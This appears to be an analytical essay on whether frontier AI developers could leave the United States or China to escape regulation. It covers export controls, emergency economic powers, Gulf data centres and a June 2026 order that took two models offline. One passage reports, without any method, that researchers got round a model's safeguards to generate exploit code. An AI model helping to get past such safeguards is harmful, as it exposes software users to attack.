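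New Chinese rules on outbound investment took effect on 1 July 2026. *China's new investment rules impact overseas expansion* (Lim and Loo, 2026) reports that the rules extend supervision across the whole life of an overseas investment and explicitly link it to national security for the first time. Ellen Cheng, an entrepreneur in Singapore who works with Chinese AI founders, told Lim and Loo that the founders were largely unfazed and still wanted to use Singapore to reach the world market. Lawyers and consultants expected delays in sensitive fields, but no general retreat. Several of these people earn their living helping Chinese companies expand abroad, so they may be inclined to see the route as still open.

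If China's claim depends on where a company began, the obvious response is to start the company elsewhere. In March, some Chinese founders were already setting up as American companies from the outset to keep access to US venture funding and advanced computers, according to Fortune (2026). Only people who can leave China have this option, and by August China was requiring AI researchers at Alibaba and DeepSeek to get permission before travelling abroad, according to *Le traumatisme Manus* (Bada, 2026).

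## Could an American frontier developer leave to escape regulation?

Manus had about a hundred employees after its move to Singapore, and its product could run on other companies' models. An American frontier developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic employs thousands of people and trains its own models on very large numbers of chips, probably most of them in the United States. Even so, AI companies have suggested several times that strict rules could drive them or their industry elsewhere.

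### Threats to leave and what followed

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which legislators were still negotiating. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it kept offering ChatGPT in the EU. Altman had threatened to give up a market, not to move the company. Withdrawing would have cost OpenAI its European revenue without changing its duties under American law.

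Other warnings were about where the industry as a whole would build. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that disputes such warnings, collects several. In April 2025 OpenAI told the British government that companies choose where to train models based on "regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost, and ease of compliance". A month earlier Anthropic had told the US government that American developers might have to relocate overseas, but it was asking for more electricity rather than lighter safety rules.

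California offers a better test, because most leading American developers are based there. In 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Its author, Scott Wiener, replied that it covered any developer doing business in California, so a company would gain nothing by moving to Texas. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so neither claim was tested.

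A lighter law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents to the state. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have stayed in the San Francisco Bay Area, but this is only weak evidence against the predictions that developers would leave. The law mostly requires developers to publish practices that several of them already had, and it caps fines at $1 million per violation. It also does not exempt developers headquartered in other states. In the relocation inequality, the saving S was small, and moving would not have secured it.

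### Why the United States could probably stop a departure

Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, written before the events of June 2026, argues that the president could block such a move without asking Congress. Redwood, an AI safety research group, considers a developer that wants to escape American control altogether. The developer would have to move its chips, employees, money and intellectual property, above all its model weights. Registering a new parent company in Dublin would not be enough, because the data centres, staff and bank accounts would still be under American law.

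Export controls apply when a company takes its own chips abroad, even if it doesn't sell them. Smugglers often move a few thousand chips at a time, but a frontier developer would have to move millions out of data centres that the government can easily watch. The developer could abandon its chips and buy new ones, but the government could press manufacturers not to sell to it by threatening their access to American equipment and software.

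The president could cut off the developer's money under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which allows the government to freeze assets and block transactions that involve a foreign interest. Almost any relocation would involve one, if only through a lease on a foreign office. Banks, cloud companies and shipping firms that helped would also break the law. Any international bank that wants to do business in the United States would have to turn the developer away.

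| What must move | Main American power over it | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Export controls | Chips already abroad keep working |
| Money | Emergency economic powers | The government must identify a threat from abroad |
| Model weights | Export controls | No standing rule lists them |
| Staff | Limits on sharing controlled technology | People can emigrate with what they know |

The government's power over chips is firmest, because it has restricted them for years. Its power over money is less certain. The emergency act requires an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, but here the threat would start with an American company's decision. Governments have interpreted the phrase broadly, though the US Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that the act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research answers that tariffs are taxes, whereas blocking transactions is a restriction.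 A company that could not pay its staff during a freeze might not recover, even if a court eventually lifted the freeze.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights "the cleanest fit" for export controls because they are the actual technology. The Diffusion Rule would have put some weights on the control list, but the Trump administration abandoned the rule. The government can fill that gap quickly by notifying an individual company by letter that it needs a licence. The emergency act is a weaker basis for controlling weights because it exempts "informational materials", which could include a model, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

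Export rules also exempt software that is widely available. A developer could try to use that exemption by publishing its weights before it left, but then any rival could download them.

### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the government went further than Redwood's argument required, restricting who could query a model even though its weights had not moved.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two most powerful models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply and no way to verify users' nationality in that time, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by the law firm Spencer Fane. It switched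 both models off for everyone.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had got round Fable's safeguards. They had used the model to find software flaws and write code showing how to exploit them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and that other public models could find them too. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed a letter calling the threat overstated.

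Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the order's two legal grounds. One was a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The government had never used these powers to demand a licence for every foreigner in the world. The order also broke with the department's long-held position that remote use is not an export, a position that had made chip rental lawful.

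Harvard Law Review compares access to a model with access to ordinary software. Under export rules, giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as an export, even though a skilled engineer could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why access to a chatbot should be treated differently, though the government might argue that a foreign rival could use the model's answers to train a copy, a technique called distillation.

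On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models (also reported in Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for new models, and report malicious activity. It had also trained a filter that blocks over 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon found. The department reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

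An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had sued a week before the withdrawal, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. Anthropic obeyed the order but objected publicly. The episode is good evidence that the government can act within hours and that a developer will comply, but it does not show that the order was lawful.

R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. Inspectors can track a chip by its serial number, but they can't track a copied file. This is a strong argument if the aim is to stop a thief or a spy, but it matters less for a company that wants to serve millions of customers from abroad, because it would need many chips to run the model, and the United States can restrict those.

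### Political will and Europe's invitations

The government's legal power to stop a developer from leaving matters only if it is willing to use it. Redwood Research thinks it very unlikely that the government would be happy to see a developer go, and compares such a move to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing that it was moving to Canada. Republican and Democratic administrations have both treated AI leadership as a matter of national security. Even a poor relationship with the government evidently does not leave a company free to take its technology elsewhere. In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them. Less than four months later, the government considered two newer models too dangerous for foreigners to use.

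A developer would not necessarily be safe in a friendly country. The United States has used sanctions to make European companies comply with its policy on Iran, and has threatened allies to make them enforce its chip controls. It could limit the diplomatic damage by targeting the developer's executives and its access to American services rather than the host government.

Two European politicians have nevertheless invited Anthropic. One of them, the German member of parliament Matthias Mieves, proposed in March 2026 that it open a new base in Berlin, Paris or Munich, with European investors and a promise of government partnerships. According to *AI* (2026), a report by the German broadcaster DW, Mieves thought Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use suited European law. Daniel Abbou, who heads Germany's AI industry association, called the plan unrealistic. Anthropic's main investors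 include Amazon and Google, and it depends on American cloud companies and capital markets, so he feared that moving could endanger its contracts and funding. Abbou preferred a joint research laboratory in Europe.

During the June restrictions, Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, sent the European Commission a letter proposing to look into the "strategic establishment" of Anthropic inside the EU, as Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reported. He wanted Europeans to be able to keep using the best models. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) notes that the letter did not specify whether he meant a subsidiary, an equity stake or a data storage arrangement.

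Neither invitation offered an escape from safety rules. Anthropic already has to follow the AI Act for the models it sells in the EU, and a European base would have brought more of its business under EU law. Pröll was offering relief from American restrictions on access.

A European base probably could not have provided that relief. The June order covered exports from the United States, re-exports, and transfers within a foreign country. Anthropic would have needed a licence to send the model to a data centre in Vienna, and possibly another to give a copy to an Austrian company once the model was there. Only a developer that no longer relied on American technology, money or people could safely ignore such an order.

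### Where the chips are

The research group Epoch AI estimates that the United States and China control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure (cited in Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). Abiri cites a 2025 estimate that the United States has about ten times as much as China. Together, these figures would put the US share at about four-fifths. This is only a rough guide, because the estimates come from different researchers and "control" may include data centres that American companies own abroad. Redwood Research found no good breakdown for each frontier developer, but says Microsoft, Amazon and Google have almost all their AI data centres in the United States.

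Some of the largest plans outside the United States are in the Gulf. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. OpenAI and its partners said they would build one gigawatt of it, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026. Their target for the United States was ten gigawatts. In November 2025 Elon Musk's xAI agreed to develop a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, a Saudi state-backed company.

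Electricity, land and money explain these plans better than AI regulation does. An American data centre may wait years for a grid connection, while Gulf governments can supply power, permits and investment quickly. Developers had little reason to move there to escape safety rules, since the United States had almost no binding federal ones in 2025. Europe's data centres, by contrast, are behind. Nolan lists high energy costs, scarce capital and regulation among the reasons, and the European Commission wants to triple capacity in five to seven years.

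The Gulf projects also depend on American permission. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips to Humain and the same number to G42, an Emirati company. A data centre in Abu Dhabi may save an American developer time and money, but the developer's headquarters, staff and legal duties stay in the United States.

A series of such projects could still add up to a departure. Suppose a developer has 90% of its compute in the United States and doubles its total every year. If it put all its new capacity abroad, the foreign share would rise from 10% to 55% after one year and 78% after two. If it put only 30% of new capacity abroad, the foreign share would rise to 20% and then 25%, and would never exceed 30%. A fast-growing developer's existing data centres would therefore not keep it in the United States for long, but it would still depend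 on the country for new chips.

Redwood Research expects Washington to resist a gradual move as well. This is the least certain part of its argument, because each foreign data centre has an ordinary commercial purpose and the government has so far encouraged some of them. The Biden administration's abandoned rule would have required American companies to keep at least half their compute in the United States. Without such a limit, officials would have to judge when overseas expansion amounted to leaving. Moving the headquarters abroad would be one clear warning sign, since the developer could then lose the exemption for American companies in the chip-rental rules of November 2026.

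### Whether safety rules drive development away

People who expect developers to leave usually argue that they will go wherever compliance is cheapest. United Nations University compares them to merchants who avoided a king's tax by docking a little further along the coast, but gives no data on how many AI developers have moved.

Nussbaum (2023), in *Offshore*, gives a more detailed prediction based on money laundering. In one hypothetical example, a company in Bermuda licenses a model from Ireland, runs it in a rented Brazilian data centre and sends the profits to Guernsey, to produce election misinformation that its home country forbids. Nussbaum argues that if owners can use flags of convenience for something as large and visible as a ship, regulators will find software even harder to control. But a ship with a Liberian flag still has to pass inspection in European ports, and the largest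 models need data centres, which are as visible as ships and cannot be moved.

Abiri disputes the premise that safety rules slow developers down enough to matter. Companies in a British regulatory sandbox for financial products got authorisation 40% faster than usual, and those that completed their tests attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. The median review time for American drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after Congress reformed the process. Abiri follows Bradford in blaming Europe's weakness in technology more on shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy rules, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour law than on digital regulation.

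These examples show that regulators can work quickly, but they are much weaker evidence about where an AI developer would locate. The companies in the British sandbox had applied and been selected, so they may already have been stronger than their peers. The drug figures compare slow regulation with faster regulation, not with no regulation. Abiri also accepts that bad rules can be expensive, citing an estimate that the Dodd-Frank Act raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year.

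China's experience supports both sides. Its rules on generative AI held up Baidu's chatbot for about six months in 2023, but most leading models later passed review within weeks. A six-month delay would seriously set back a frontier developer, but a review of a few weeks might not, especially if competitors had to pass it too.

The record of American developers fits Abiri's view better than it fits predictions that they would leave, though the rules they have faced so far have been light. Nobody has yet tested whether a developer would stay if a rule stopped it from training or using its best model for months.

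### Smaller companies and departing staff

A small developer could leave more easily. It may need only a few thousand chips, which it can rent, and its departure would attract little attention. The cost of reaching a given level of ability also falls every year. According to Abiri, training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. Nussbaum predicted in 2023 that capable systems would spread from large companies, which have reputations to protect, to smaller ones with less to lose. A law that covers only the largest developers would not apply to these smaller companies, wherever they settled.

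So far, many start-ups have moved to the United States. In a survey by the British group Tech Nation, 43% of UK founders said they were considering moving their headquarters abroad, and the group described an "exodus of capital and companies to the US". Abbou says many German AI companies go there because they cannot find enough money to grow at home. The United States also has lighter AI rules than the EU, which may be part of the reason, but founders and industry groups mostly talk about capital.

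The next frontier developer could also start abroad. It would still need to obtain chips, but it would not have to move any chips or weights out of the United States. Redwood Research concedes that its proposed measures probably would not stop people from leaving with their private money, but doubts that those people would remember enough to compete with the company they left.

Abiri gives reasons to take staff departures more seriously. Trade secret law protects specific information but not an employee's general skill, and 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, which shows what departing staff can do. But they stayed in the United States, with access to American investors and cloud companies. A group that left for a country without these would have a much harder time.

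Export controls on AI models could drive researchers out of the United States. If the controls covered model weights, foreign employees without permanent residence would need a licence to work on them. Rozenshtein warns that this would make it very difficult for American developers to recruit abroad. Foreign researchers could then take their skills to competitors in other countries, which the controls were meant to prevent.

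### A developer that cannot leave

Redwood's argument implies that companies cannot credibly threaten to leave to prevent regulation, but the government might still choose not to regulate them. It wants to keep developers mainly for the military and economic advantage they bring, and for the same reason it is wary of rules that might slow them down. Senator Ted Cruz, for instance, said the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, not to burden developers with "European-style regulations". A developer that cannot leave can also lobby for weaker rules at home, as banks did with Basel III.

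An executive order of 2 June explicitly rejected mandatory licences and set up a voluntary scheme in which developers give officials access to new models up to 30 days before release. But ten days later the Commerce Department forced two models offline because of a suspected safety flaw.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export-control bureau, told Congress in July that companies now knew it had tools it could use if they ignored the voluntary scheme, according to S&P Global (2026). He also said that the other departments that normally review export licences had not needed to approve the letter to Anthropic, and he doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security".

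A private letter can stop one company quickly, but it gives other developers little idea of what they must do. Spencer Fane points out that the settlement with Anthropic has no published criteria for bringing back the controls, no right of appeal and no standard for the rest of the industry. Officials could therefore treat companies they favour more leniently than those they dislike.

The ability to leave can also protect a company from its own government. Redwood Research lists democratic backsliding and the political use of state power among the reasons a developer might want to leave. A government that can stop a developer from leaving has more power to enforce safety rules, but also to make the developer drop its own limits on surveillance or weapons.

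These questions bear on legislation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Its five elements are risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and pacing the frontier. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their own successors. Under the speed limit, a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

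If a developer produced such a model every six months, the wait would take up a third to a half of the time between models. Research could continue with older models, so progress would slow by less than that. Even so, the rule would burden a developer far more than publishing a safety plan under SB 53, and S would be correspondingly larger.

The threat of losing market access would do little to enforce the speed limit, because the developer would break it inside its own laboratory, before it had anything to sell. The AI Act largely does not regulate such internal use. Enforcement would therefore depend on American power over the company and on embedded evaluators who could see which model its researchers were using. A developer might try to run the restricted model at a foreign subsidiary, so the law would have to cover the whole corporate group, a lesson banking supervisors learned from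 the collapse of BCCI.

Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI* that the politics may change in January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. Anthropic is already testing a 14-day version of the speed limit on itself. The White House has supported steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry.

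Keeping American developers at home would not slow their rivals abroad. Amodei wants to keep chip export controls and seek agreement with China on safety. Critics can reply that a wait of two or three months is a serious loss if foreign developers are only months behind. Abiri cites a comparison in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, but concludes that safeguards are not worth giving up for such a short lead.
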